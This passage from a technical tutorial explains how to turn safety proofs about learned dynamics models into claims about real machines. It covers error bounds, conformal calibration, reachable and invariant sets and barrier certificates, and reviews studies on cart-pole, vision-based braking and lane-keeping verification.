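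A true upper bound on the steepness of f has to come from physics. The pole's angular acceleration near upright is about 30.6 times its angle, and this factor is inversely proportional to the pole's length. If the length is known only to within 10%, the shortest possible pole gives a factor of 34, which raises the map's constant from 1.61 to 1.68 for a time step of 0.02 s. This bound holds as long as gravity is the only source of steepness. A hinge that sticks and then suddenly releases would make f steeper than the calculated bound.

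Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. A ball that reaches a wall just before the end of a time step has already reversed its velocity, while one that starts slightly further away has not. The two starting states can be arbitrarily close together, yet the velocities one step later differ by a fixed amount. A robot that makes hard contact with objects therefore needs a separate analysis of each contact condition, or a statistical bound.

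If f is a simulator, an engineer can in principle derive L_f from its code, but the resulting ε describes only the difference between the model and the simulator.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives, for each input x, an estimate μ(x) of one output of f and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near the samples and grows with the distance from them. The engineer chooses a kernel, a function that sets how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. The kernel also defines a norm that measures the size and roughness of a function. If the norm of f is at most B and the measurements are exact, then

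|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B · σ(x)

at every x. With noisy measurements, a similar bound with a larger multiplier holds at all inputs at once with a chosen probability, provided that the noise also has a known limit on its spread. This is stricter than the familiar band of two standard deviations, which applies to one input at a time and assumes that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process can need far fewer samples than a Lipschitz bound because it interpolates. With the usual bell-shaped kernel of height 1, σ is 0.1 at a point one tenth of the kernel's length scale from a single exact sample. Adding a second exact sample at the same distance on the other side reduces σ to 0.007. If the model had the same error at both samples, the second sample would not improve a Lipschitz bound at the midpoint.

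In return, the Gaussian process needs a much stronger assumption. B replaces L_f, and data can again give only a lower bound on it. The bell-shaped kernel also excludes any function with a kink, however large B is, such as the kink produced when a pusher touches an object and it starts to slide. Fitting the process to the difference f − f̂ creates the same problem if f̂ is a ReLU network, because the network's kinks appear in the difference even when f is smooth. The engineer can instead fit the process to f and bound the distance between μ and f̂, since both have known formulas.

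### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the smoothness of f. The engineer collects k calibration cases that played no part in training and calculates an error score for each. If the next case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking. The bound is the calibration score with rank

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The next score is then within the bound with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest score.

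The calculation requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive states of a single run are not, because each depends on the one before.

If each case is a single random state, 95% of one-step errors fall within the resulting limit. This limit is weaker than ε, which must bound the error at every state in the region. In a 50-step rollout, an average of 2.5 errors may exceed the limit, and a single large one is enough to take the real state outside the computed sets.

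### The enlarged recursion

Once the verifier has a valid ε, including it in the reachable sets is simple. After each step, the verifier adds every possible error to every predicted state:

X(t+1) = f̂(X(t)) ⊕ B_ε.

Here X(t) is the computed set at step t, B_ε is a ball of radius ε around zero, and ⊕ means adding each vector in the ball to each state in the set. With a controller π in the loop, f̂(x, π(x)) replaces f̂(x).

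If the real state xₜ is in X(t), then the model's prediction f̂(xₜ) is in f̂(X(t)), and the real next state f(xₜ) is within ε of that prediction. The real next state is therefore in X(t+1), and the same argument applies to each later step. As with the error recursion, X(t) must stay inside the region where the bound ε holds. The argument still holds with a controller, because the controller acts on the real state, which is in X(t).

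Suppose the model stretches differences by L = 1.1 at each step, the starting set has a half-width of 0.01, and ε is 0.001. The unsafe set is 0.1 away from the predicted trajectory throughout. The half-width r follows

r(t+1) = 1.1 · r(t) + 0.001,

which gives r(t) = 0.02 × 1.1ᵗ − 0.01. It is 0.091 after 17 steps and 0.101 after 18, so the verifier can prove 17 steps. If the set computation is also loose and adds 5% of width at each step, the factor becomes 1.155 and the proof covers only 12 steps.

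The table gives the number of provable steps for other values of ε.

| One-step error ε | Exact sets | Sets 5% too wide per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (model only) | 24 | 15 |
| 0.0001 | 23 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 17 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 5 |

With exact sets, a proof about the model alone would cover 24 steps, but only 17 of them hold for the real system at ε = 0.001. Reducing the model's error tenfold recovers six of the seven lost steps. With loose sets, it recovers only three of the lost steps. Below an ε of about 0.0001, the horizon depends on the starting set and how loose the computed sets are, so further training is not worth the effort. The last row corresponds to the grid of samples above. Even if the model had no error at any sample, 22,500 samples in two dimensions would guarantee only an ε of 0.01, and an ε of 0.001 would take 2.25 million.

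The verifier could also compute the model's sets without ε and then widen each one by the error recursion's bound. In this example with loose sets, it would prove 13 steps instead of 12, because the looseness would no longer enlarge the errors. In most nonlinear systems, however, the enlarged recursion gives a longer horizon because it carries earlier errors through the model along with the set. Errors in a shrinking direction therefore shrink, while the error recursion multiplies all errors by the worst-case L.

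The error set can also have a different width in each dimension. If the model predicts position ten times more accurately than velocity, a box that is narrower in position fits the errors better than a round ball. A Lipschitz-based ε can also vary across the state space, with smaller values where samples are dense. But if the computed set grows beyond the well-sampled states, the larger ε there makes the next set grow even faster.

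In linear bound propagation, the error is another input to the network, with one entry per state variable at every step. Chen and colleagues included the disturbance in their second cart-pole model this way.

### Asking how much error a proof can bear

When no one can establish ε, the verifier can instead calculate the largest ε for which the proof still succeeds. In the example with exact sets, a 10-step claim can be proved for ε up to 0.0046. An engineer can then judge whether the model is plausibly that accurate.

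*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) computes reachable sets for known equations with an assumed limit on their error. One of its examples is the mountain car, whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. A neural controller chooses a command of −1 (full reverse), 0 (no power) or 1 (full forward). A disturbance representing the model's error changes the command by up to w at every step. This error acts directly on the velocity, so the reachable sets widen only in the directions it can affect.

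The proof that the car reaches the top from every starting state succeeded up to w = 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with a disturbance that always opposed the engine, the car still reached the top for w below 0.5. The true limit is therefore probably between 0.25 and 0.5, and Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap to overestimating the reachable sets. Random disturbances made no visible difference at any size they tried, since pushes in opposite directions cancel, so tests with random noise would have missed the problem.

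Their other example is a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. For most of these instructions, the proof assumes that the pilot complies by accelerating at between a quarter and a third of g. If the pilot may accelerate at up to half of g, the reachable set overlaps the collision zone and the proof fails.

The proof also fails if the pilot can react up to three seconds late. An error bound ε would describe this delay poorly, because a late reaction can change the direction of the acceleration. Julian and Kochenderfer instead kept track of the most recent instructions and let the pilot follow any of them. They restored the proof by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once.

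### A statistical guarantee over a whole horizon

Suppose an engineer wants the real trajectory to stay inside the widened sets for 50 steps with probability at least 95%. One way is to calibrate a separate error bound for each step and split the 5% risk equally among them. Each bound may then fail with probability at most 0.1%, and the total risk is at most 5% even if the failures are related. But a finite bound at the 99.9% level requires at least 999 calibration trajectories. With fewer, the rank r exceeds k, so there is no score to use as the bound and it is infinite.

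The engineer needs far fewer trajectories if each one gets a single score, the largest error at any of its 50 steps. A bound on this score covers all the steps together, so a 95% bound is enough, and that requires only 19 trajectories. The bound is the largest of the 19 scores.

The engineer can score either the largest one-step error along the trajectory or the largest distance between the real trajectory and the model's rollout. A bound on the one-step error can replace ε in the enlarged recursion, and the guarantee then holds with 95% probability. A bound on the distance is added directly to the model's sets. The second option is usually tighter because the measured distance reflects how much errors actually grew, while the recursion assumes the worst growth the model allows.

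A single score for the whole rollout widens the set by the same amount at step 1 as at step 50, although the error is usually far smaller at the start. Dividing the error at each step by its typical size at that step avoids this, if the engineer fixes the typical sizes beforehand using other data.

Nineteen trajectories are also a small sample. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With k = 19, about one set in seven gives a bound that holds for fewer than 90% of future trajectories. To be 99.9% confident that the largest calibration score covers at least 95% of future trajectories, the engineer needs 135 calibration trajectories.

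Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, give such a guarantee with a confidence level, using a method called scenario optimisation. For a risk ε₀, a confidence of 1 − β and d unknown numbers to choose, their formula asks for

N ≥ (2/ε₀)(ln(1/β) + d)

samples. One number at 5% risk and 99.9% confidence takes 317 samples, more than the 135 above because the formula also covers harder problems. A separate bound for each of 50 steps, all holding together, takes 2,277.

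In a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, they use the method instead of a Lipschitz constant. They draw pairs of nearby starting states, apply the same actions to both, and record the largest distance between the two trajectories at each time. This avoids the pessimism of multiplying worst-case factors, but the resulting bound covers only most pairs drawn in the same way, not every pair of states as a Lipschitz bound does. Because both trajectories use the same actions, the sampled bound also leaves out the controller's reaction to the difference between them.

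Smith and colleagues also certify small regions during the race. They sample starting states in a ball, and if any sample fails, they shrink the ball and draw new samples. They apply the guarantee only to the final batch and leave analysis of the complete procedure to future work. Repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck, but with M attempts the probability of a false certificate is at most M times β.

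### When the policy or the environment changes

A conformal bound holds for trajectories from the same source as the calibration data. Changing the controller changes the states the machine visits and therefore the distribution of the scores. For example, scores collected while a gentle controller keeps a pole within 5 degrees of upright don't measure the model's errors at 30 degrees, where a faster controller may take the pole.

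Recalibrating under the new controller restores the guarantee, but it requires running the controller on the real machine before anyone has shown that the controller is safe. The problem is worst in reinforcement learning, where the controller changes after every update. A planner that exploits the model's errors can also produce errors larger than any in the calibration set.

A worst-case ε still holds if the controller changes, as long as the states and actions stay inside the region for which it was established. But a change in the environment, such as a heavier load, a worn belt or a wet floor, alters f and therefore the model's errors, so ε no longer applies.

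If the distribution of deployment trajectories is within η of the calibration distribution in total variation distance, the probability of staying within the bound falls by at most η. For a very noisy system whose transition probabilities change by at most 0.001 per step, η is at most 0.05 over 50 steps, so the 95% guarantee drops to 90%. For a nearly deterministic machine, total variation is again too strict to be useful, since making the pole one gram heavier can put η close to 1.

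Even without any change, the guarantee is weaker than a claim about every starting state in X₀. It allows 5% of trajectories to leave the computed sets, and these may all start in the same small region of X₀. A machine that performs the task 100 times a day could leave the sets five times a day on average. Those runs may not end in a collision, but the proof does not cover them.

### Two studies with a camera in the loop

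When a controller acts on camera images, verifying it requires a model of what the camera shows at each state. Researchers can replace the camera with a world model, a network trained to generate the images, and keep known equations for the motion. Errors in the generated images then matter through their effect on the trajectory.

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) bound this effect with conformal prediction. Their world model generates a 96 by 96 pixel greyscale image from the state. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of states and images for each system. The loss penalises pixel errors and differences between the controller's actions on the generated and true images. They then passed star sets through the world model and the controller for 20 steps.

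The claim to verify is that the state is in a goal set at step 20. For the cart-pole, this means the pole is within 12 degrees of upright. The researchers divided each set of starting states into 3,600 to 6,400 cells and tried to prove the claim for each cell. They counted a cell as truly successful if 100 sampled starts all reached the goal with the true images.

To account for the world model's error, they ran the system from random starting states, once with true images and once with images generated by the world model. They scored each pair of trajectories by the largest distance between them at any step, measured as the sum of the differences in all the state variables. They then widened the computed reachable set by the 95% bound on this score.

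| System | 95% bound on trajectory error | Successful cells proved without the bound | Successful cells proved with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Mountain car | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

Geng and colleagues call the percentages recall. They explain the metrics in terms of unsafe cells, but the fall in recall makes sense only if a positive result is a proof of success, because widening the reachable sets can remove proofs but cannot add them.

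For the cart-pole, the goal allows 0.209 radians (12 degrees) of tilt, but the error bound takes up 0.093 radians, so the model's reachable set must stay within 6.7 degrees. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the cart-pole's sensitivity to small errors. Their distance measure may also contribute, since it combines position and angle in one number and then widens both by the full amount. If most of the error is in the cart's position, the angle is widened much more than necessary. A separate scale for each variable would avoid this without more data.

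The bounds are still much smaller than those for an earlier type of image model, which generates images partly from random numbers. The earlier model's bound on the cart-pole was 1.472, seven times the permitted tilt. Leaving the controller's actions out of the training loss raised the new model's bound from 0.093 to 0.111.

Under their theorem, a trajectory with true images from a random starting state has at least a 95% probability of staying inside the widened sets at all 20 steps. But in the experiments they widened only the final set, so the results support a claim about step 20 and don't show whether the pole tilted too far earlier. They report one bound for each system, so the 95% appears to be an average over all starting states. On the cart-pole, 5% of the cells is 180, and the theorem would still hold if every trajectory from those cells left the sets. They do not state how many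 calibration trajectories they used. The "real system" in these experiments is a simulator that renders images.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out that a deterministic world model produces only one image per state, so it cannot represent changes in lighting. Their model adds an input for each physical condition that affects the image. In an emergency braking task, this input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The verifier treats it as an uncertain state variable that can take a new value at every step. This allows more variation than a real 12-second drive, during which the sun hardly moves.

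In the task, a car approaches a stationary obstacle over 238 steps of 0.05 s. One network uses a 32 by 32 pixel colour image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and a neural controller sets the brakes. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. They first used simulation to search each cell for a crash, then used forward and backward reachability to try to prove the remaining cells safe.

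They proved 4,677 cells safe, found crashes in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of which they had not yet analysed. The work took 550 GPU-hours. Many of the crashes would happen with any controller. With the brakes fully on, the car slows by 7.93 m/s every second, so it cannot stop in time from about 32% of the starting states.

Backward reachability produced 4,216 of the 4,677 proofs. On a greyscale version of the task with an older image model, the same procedure resolved all 10,000 cells, while the best earlier method had left 3,868 open. These horizons are far longer than the 20 steps of Geng and colleagues, but the two studies prove different things. The proofs here show that, for every starting state in a verified cell and every sequence of sun heights, the car in the model stops before it reaches the obstacle. Apart from possible rounding errors in the bounding software,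 this result holds without exception for the world model, but it does not account for the difference between generated and true images.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera. They measure the model's quality by comparing its images with unseen ones from a driving simulator. On a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the colour model scores 0.823 and the earlier image model 0.489. They report a smaller improvement for an aircraft taxiing task, on which they did not run the verifier. A similarity score cannot replace ε because it averages over all the pixels, and a few wrong pixels at the edge of the obstacle could change the estimated distance by metres.

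A conformal bound on the trajectories could provide the missing allowance. The study has 50 complete drives that were not used in training, and a 95% bound requires at least 19. But the controller received the true state in those drives, whereas in the system under test it acts on images. The resulting mistakes would take the car through different states, so the drives are not exchangeable with those the guarantee must cover. The researchers would need to record new drives with the camera in the loop.

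## Safety claims without a fixed horizon

The proofs in the previous sections stop at step N because the verifier has to compute a new set for every step. If it finds a set that the system can never leave, it can stop there, because that set also contains all later states.

### Invariant sets

A set S is invariant if the next state is in S whenever the present state is. For the learned map f̂, a verifier can check this with a single step of set propagation. For the real system, it also has to allow for the one-step error:

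f̂(S) ⊕ B_ε ⊆ S.

As in the enlarged recursion, the set on the left contains every real state that can follow one in S, so a real trajectory that starts in S stays there. If S contains all of X₀ and does not overlap the unsafe set U, the safety claim holds for as long as ε remains a valid error bound on S. Errors do not build up, because each step of the argument compares f̂ with f at the real state, not at an earlier prediction.

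The condition is easy to check for a ball of radius r around a fixed point of f̂, which is a state that f̂ maps to itself. The model sends every state in the ball to within Lr of the centre, so the real next state is within Lr + ε of it. The real system therefore stays in the ball if

ε ≤ (1 − L)r.

With L = 0.9 and r = 0.1, ε can be as large as 0.01. If ε is 0.001, the condition holds for any radius of at least 0.01, as long as L and ε are valid throughout the ball. In a smaller ball, the error could push a state outwards by more than the contraction pulls it in. When L is 1 or more, the condition fails for every r, although a weighted norm, which changes the shape of the ball, may still work.

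A verifier can also find an invariant set while computing ordinary reachable sets. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes a controller trained with a penalty that encourages this. The computed set for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22. The step 22 set is therefore invariant, and checking steps 0 to 22 is enough for a safety claim about all time. This argument requires recursive analysis, because a one-shot set for step 23 need not cover the successors of every state in the set for step 22.

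*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) presents a method for systems with known equations and a neural controller. The method finds nested families of robust invariant sets, which the system never leaves under any allowed uncertainty, such as a bounded model error.

### Leaving the set for a few steps

A set is not invariant if trajectories that start in it leave even briefly. The weaker condition of k-step invariance allows trajectories that start in S to leave it, provided that all of them are back in S after k steps. The verifier computes the reachable sets for steps 1 to k, including ε at each step, and checks that none overlaps U and that the last lies inside S. Every later block of k steps also starts in S, so the same sets cover it.

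For example, suppose the model maps (x₁, x₂) to (1.2x₂, 0.7x₁), and let S be the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. After one step x₁ can be 1.2, so S is not invariant. Two steps multiply both variables by 0.84. The rollout error is at most ε after the first step and 2.2ε after the second, so the real state is back in S if 0.84 + 2.2ε ≤ 1, which allows an ε of about 0.07. After the first step, the real x₁ can reach 1.27, so the unsafe set must lie beyond that. A larger k usually requires a more accurate model because errors compound within each block.

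### Control-invariant sets

The sets so far belong to one fixed controller. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one permitted action keeps the next state inside. Suppose the model is

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ,

where the action u lies between −0.05 and 0.05. On the interval from −r to r, the hardest states to control are the two ends. The best action takes r to 1.1r − 0.05, and the model's error can add ε, so the interval is control invariant for the real system if

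r ≤ (0.05 − ε)/0.1.

For ε = 0.001, r can be as large as 0.49. A rollout of this model under fixed actions has L = 1.1, and its error is guaranteed to stay within a tolerance of 0.1 for only 25 steps. The claim about the interval has no time limit because the controller responds to the real state at every step. If ε is 0.05 or more, the controller is too weak to correct the model's errors, and no such interval exists.

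Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, compute such sets for ReLU dynamics models. Their algorithm covers the safe region with boxes. For each box, it looks for a single action that sends every state in the box into the region the boxes cover. It splits the boxes that fail and discards those that still fail at the smallest permitted size. The actions chosen for other boxes may lead into a discarded box, so the algorithm repeats the whole pass until it has no more boxes to discard. The remaining boxes form a control-invariant set, unless none remain. The algorithm must end because there are only finitely many boxes of the smallest size.

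The algorithm searches for an action by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the action, an interval for every neuron, and three yes-or-no variables per neuron that record whether its input is always negative, always positive or possibly either. Before solving it, the algorithm saves time by using interval arithmetic over all actions to rule out boxes that cannot reach the target region.

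Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, 5 m long and 2 m wide, that has to stay in a 3.5 m lane at 6 m/s. The dynamics model has two hidden layers, with 8 and 4 neurons, and a time step of 0.1 s. Its two state variables are the sideways positions of the car's rear and front, and its one action is the steering angle. The algorithm started from a square of safe states in which each position is within 0.75 m of the lane's centre. With steering limited to 5 degrees and a grid of 32 by 32 boxes, it finished after 27 passes, compared with a theoretical limit of 1,025. It solved 5,478 optimisation problems in about seven minutes. Halving the box width gave a larger invariant set and took 48 passes.

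With steering of up to 20 degrees, the invariant set was the whole square. Under the car's equations of motion, when the rear is at one limit and the front at the other, the car heads across the lane at 0.3 radians and its front moves outwards by 0.18 m per step. Steering at 5 degrees corrects this by only 0.05 m per step, while steering at 20 degrees corrects it by 0.22 m, which is enough to keep the front inside.

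The guarantee covers only the network, and Li and colleagues leave the network's mismatch with the car's equations to future work. In their tests the model's error stayed below 0.00012, which appears to be a squared distance. If so, the largest error was at most about 1.1 cm. In the 20-degree set, a car driving parallel to the lane with its front and rear both at the limit will have its rear exactly at the limit one step later, however it steers, because steering changes the heading first. Any outward error, however small, then takes the car out of the set. A verifier could allow for ε by widening every predicted box before checking where it lands, but the resulting set would be smaller.

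Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, argue that mixed-integer programs scale poorly to larger networks and work only with piecewise-linear activations. They study models that add a neural correction to known equations. For each box of states, linear bounds like CROWN's express the edges of the next box as linear functions of the action. As the action varies, the next box can start or stop fitting inside the set only when one of its edges crosses a grid line. These crossings divide the possible actions into finitely many regions, so testing one action from each is enough.

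Their method also finds states that no controller can keep safe. It rules out any box from which every action leads out of the permitted region or into boxes already ruled out. The model's largest control-invariant set therefore lies between a computed inner set and a computed outer set. If a starting state is outside the outer set, a finer grid will not help, and the engineer has to change the machine or its limits.

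Both methods divide the state space into boxes, so the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does when a verifier splits a starting set.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant set with a function B instead of a list of boxes. For a model with its controller included, the conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀.
- B(x) > 0 for every x in U.
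- B(f̂(x)) ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant set that contains X₀ and avoids U. Many methods replace the last condition with the stricter B(f̂(x)) ≤ B(x), so that B never increases.

To cover the real system, the verifier has to tighten the third condition. If L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B, a model error of ε changes the value of B by at most L_B·ε, so it is enough that

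B(f̂(x)) + L_B·ε ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0.

If B(x) is the distance from a fixed point minus r, then L_B is 1 and the condition reduces to the one for a ball. A steeper B needs a wider margin. For L_B = 20 and ε = 0.001, B must be at most −0.02 after every step. Multiplying B by a small constant does not help, because it shrinks the required margin and the available margin by the same factor.

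Treating the model's error as an extra input can often make verification less pessimistic than using the L_B term, because it takes into account the actual shape of B near each predicted state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) distinguishes control certificates, which require only that some suitable input exists, from robust certificates, which must hold for every possible input. When the input is the model's error, the engineer needs a robust certificate.

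In continuous time, a trajectory has to cross the boundary B(x) = 0 to leave the set. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) states the conditions for this case, with the sign of B reversed. A discrete-time trajectory can jump over the boundary from deep inside the set, so the third condition has to hold at every state in the set.

When B is a neural network, researchers usually train it on sampled states and then check it over the whole region. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do the check with an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The solver searches for a state where B violates one of the certificate's conditions. If it finds one, they add that state to the training data and train B again. If it proves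 that none exists, B is a valid certificate. The loop may also run until someone stops it, which leaves the safety of the system undecided.

Their certificates allow B to rise for a few steps. For a chosen number of steps k and an allowance c > 0:

- B(x) ≤ 0 on X₀, and B(x) > (k − 1)c on U.
- One step raises B by at most c, from any state with B(x) ≤ (k − 1)c.
- After k steps, B is no higher than at the start, from any state with B(x) ≤ 0.

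If a trajectory starts with B ≤ 0, B can rise to at most (k − 1)c before it must return to zero or below. In the two-step example above, let B be the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, minus 1. This B fails the ordinary conditions because one step can raise it from 0 to 0.2. With k = 2 and c = 0.25, it is a valid certificate for the model if the unsafe set lies outside the square of half-width 1.25.

Wooding and colleagues make strong assumptions about dynamics they describe as unknown. The next state must be a fixed matrix times a list of known terms, such as x₁² or sin x₂, and the list must include every term in the real system. The data must also be noise-free. Under these assumptions, if the list has M terms, a single trajectory with at least M suitably varied samples determines the system exactly, so ε is zero. If friction adds a term that is not on the list, the proof no longer applies to the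 real system. They also point to related methods that allow missing terms if their size has a known limit, which amounts to assuming a bound on ε.

### Verifying again after each measurement

If no invariant set contains all the states a task requires, an engineer can verify safety over a short horizon, let the machine act for one step, measure the new state and verify again. Each proof starts from a small box around the latest measurement, so the model's error has only a few steps to grow.

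On its own, this procedure can fail even when every proof is correct. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and chooses a new action every 0.1 s. It needs 25 m to stop. The verifier accepts any plan that is safe for the next second. When the car is 21 m from the wall, the verifier accepts a plan to continue at 20 m/s, because the car will cover only 20 m in that second. One step later, at 19 m, it rejects that plan but accepts full braking, which takes the car only 16 m in the next second. The car then hits the wall at 9.8 m/s. The crash became unavoidable once the car was less than 25 m from the wall, but the verifier still accepted plans after that because they were safe for one second.

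The remedy is to end every plan with a fallback, a sequence of actions that takes the machine to an invariant safe set. For the car, this set consists of states in which it is stationary. Each plan consists of one new action followed by full braking to a stop, and the verifier must prove the whole plan safe. The car takes the new action only if the proof succeeds in time. Otherwise, it continues with the fallback from the previous plan, which has already been proven safe. The car may therefore keep its speed for another step only if it is at least 27 m from the wall, because it needs 2 m for the step and 25 m to stop.

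The required horizon now depends on how long the fallback takes, not on how long the drive lasts. The car needs 2.5 s to stop, so each proof covers 26 steps. With a guaranteed horizon of 25 steps, as in the one-variable example, the proof would fall one step short. Measuring more often does not help if the guaranteed horizon is shorter than the fallback, because the proof must cover the whole fallback before the machine commits to the next action.

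The measurements also test the error bound. If a measured state lies outside the set computed for that step by more than the sensor's error, the model's error has exceeded ε. The proof that the stored fallback is safe assumed the same ε, so it is no longer valid either, although following the fallback may still be the best choice.

Li and colleagues' controller plans five steps ahead but requires only the first predicted state to be in their control-invariant set, since it carries out only the first action before planning again. From every state in the set, some action keeps the next state inside it under the network's dynamics, so the planning problem always has a solution for the network. Solving it took 7.4 milliseconds on average, well within the 100-millisecond time step. The earlier search also stored a safe action for each box, which can serve as a fallback if the planner fails. But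 if a model error takes the real car out of the set, a solution may not exist.

In the drone race by Smith and colleagues, a learned controller flies the drone only from states with a statistical certificate. From other states, a planner that uses the equations of motion steers the drone towards the nearest certified region. This planner is a weaker fallback than full braking, because there is no proof that it will reach that region safely. The certificates also cover only a limited number of steps. Smith and colleagues use the planner again once the drone has reached its target, since a controller trained to reach a set safely may not keep the drone in it.

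### Conserved and slowly changing quantities

Some safety claims don't depend on the full state. *Certified World Models* found that a conserved quantity can stay predictable much longer than the chaotic part of the same system. If a quantity q starts at a distance m below a limit and changes by at most η per step, the claim that q stays below the limit holds for at least m/η steps.

A double pendulum, with one arm hanging from the end of another, can move chaotically. Suppose each arm is 1 m long and has negligible weight, with a 1 kg mass at its end. Lifting the inner arm to the top takes at least 39.2 joules, measured from the position where both arms hang straight down. If the pendulum starts with 30 joules and has no motor, friction can only reduce its energy, so the inner arm will never go over the top. With a motor that supplies at most 1 watt, the claim holds for 9.2 seconds, or 460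 steps of 0.02 s, by which time a prediction of the exact angles may be worthless.

This proof does not use f̂ or ε, because the limit on the change in energy comes from physics. If q is only approximately conserved for some unknown reason, the engineer has to bound its change in the real system. Small drift in the network's rollouts does not establish that bound, since the network may conserve a quantity that the machine does not.

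The unsafe set must also be expressible in terms of q. The energy limit shows that the arm cannot go over the top, but not that its tip will miss a person standing within reach.

### Cases that remain uncovered

An unstable system without strong enough control may have no useful invariant set, in which case the verifier can prove safety only for a limited number of steps. In the one-variable example, a state above 0.5 keeps growing in the model whatever the controller does. A better model would not change this, because the controller is too weak. A fallback cannot help either if there is no safe set for it to reach, as with a falling pole, which conserves its energy almost until it hits the ground.

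Repeated verification does not work for irreversible actions. When a robot throws an object, it has no fallback after the release, so a proof made beforehand has to cover the whole flight and the landing. If the flight lasts 40 steps and the guaranteed horizon is 25, the robot can detect an error by measuring the object in the air but cannot correct it. If the whole area the object could reach at its release speed is clear, the engineer could still rely on a coarser claim, such as the greatest distance it can travel.

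Harm can also appear after the last measurement. An insulin pump can stop pumping as a fallback, but a dose it has already given can keep lowering the patient's blood sugar for hours. Suppose the effect lasts four hours and the patient takes off the glucose sensor after one. A model with five-minute steps then has to predict the remaining 36 steps without correction. An invariant set could cover those hours only if its state variables included the insulin still in the body. Two patients with the same blood sugar can have very different amounts of insulin still to act, so a bound on the next reading that uses only present blood sugar cannot be tight and still hold for both patients.

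## Judging a verified claim about a learned world model

A safety proof about a learned model can be correct and still give little assurance about the real system. The table lists six questions a reader can ask to find out how much of the proof carries over, each with an answer that would keep the claim from applying to that system.

| Question | Answer that defeats the claim |
|---|---|
| Is it about the model or the world? | Only about the model |
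| Which states and actions does it cover? | The machine can start outside them or drift out of them |
| How many steps does it cover, and how long do they last? | Harm can occur after the last step |
| How did the researchers obtain ε? | From average test error, or they have no bound |
| How much of the safety margin remains at the last step? | None, once the model's error is included |
| Does the policy drive the system to where the model is worst? | Yes, and the error bound does not cover those states |

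The conditions that a verified claim covers are often hard to find. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that operating limits, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside the world model. If a car's network was trained on clear weather, it still returns a prediction in fog, with nothing to mark it as unreliable. The engineer therefore has to list the covered conditions separately and give the car some way to detect when it has left them.

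Step counts alone can be misleading because step length varies between benchmarks. The cart-pole benchmark's 500 steps last 10 seconds, while the spacecraft docking benchmark's 40 control updates last 40 seconds.

An error bound can also become invalid over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an automated car that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the record would then no longer reflect the conditions the car faces.

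*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot, trained mostly in the main corridor, that finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data include none of the forklifts that use it. The high reward therefore gives the policy a reason to send the robot where the model is wrong.

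### The questions applied to a cart-pole with a camera

The camera-controlled cart-pole of Geng and colleagues is a good test case because they measured their image model's error. They claim that the pole is within 12 degrees of upright at step 20.

Because the claim allows for that error, it applies to the simulator that rendered the true images as well as to the world model. A claim about a physical cart-pole would also need a bound on the simulator's errors.

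The claim covers one fixed controller and the cells of starting states for which the proof succeeded. When the proof included the error bound, it succeeded for only 13% of the cells from which the controller succeeded in tests.

If each step lasts 0.02 seconds, as in the benchmark, 20 steps last 0.4 seconds. The benchmark's pole takes about that long to fall from 2.9 to 12 degrees from upright when it is released at rest and its cart is held still. If the pole here falls no faster, a controller that did nothing would also meet the claim when the pole starts close to upright.

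The conformal error bound holds for 95% of random starts on average, but not necessarily for 95% of starts in the proved cells. If the controller succeeds from every cell, the proved cells contain 13% of the starts. The permitted 5% of failures could all fall in those cells, giving them a failure rate of 38%. The 100 successful test runs in each cell make such a rate very unlikely, but testing can't rule it out. To guarantee 95% within the proved cells, the researchers would have to calibrate the bound on starts from those cells.

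The error bound uses 44% of the permitted tilt before the verifier accounts for any spread in the reachable set. If the error kept growing by a factor of 1.11 per step, as a small tilt of the benchmark's pole does, it would use all of the permitted tilt within eight more steps, and the proof could not reach step 28 however tightly the verifier computed the sets.

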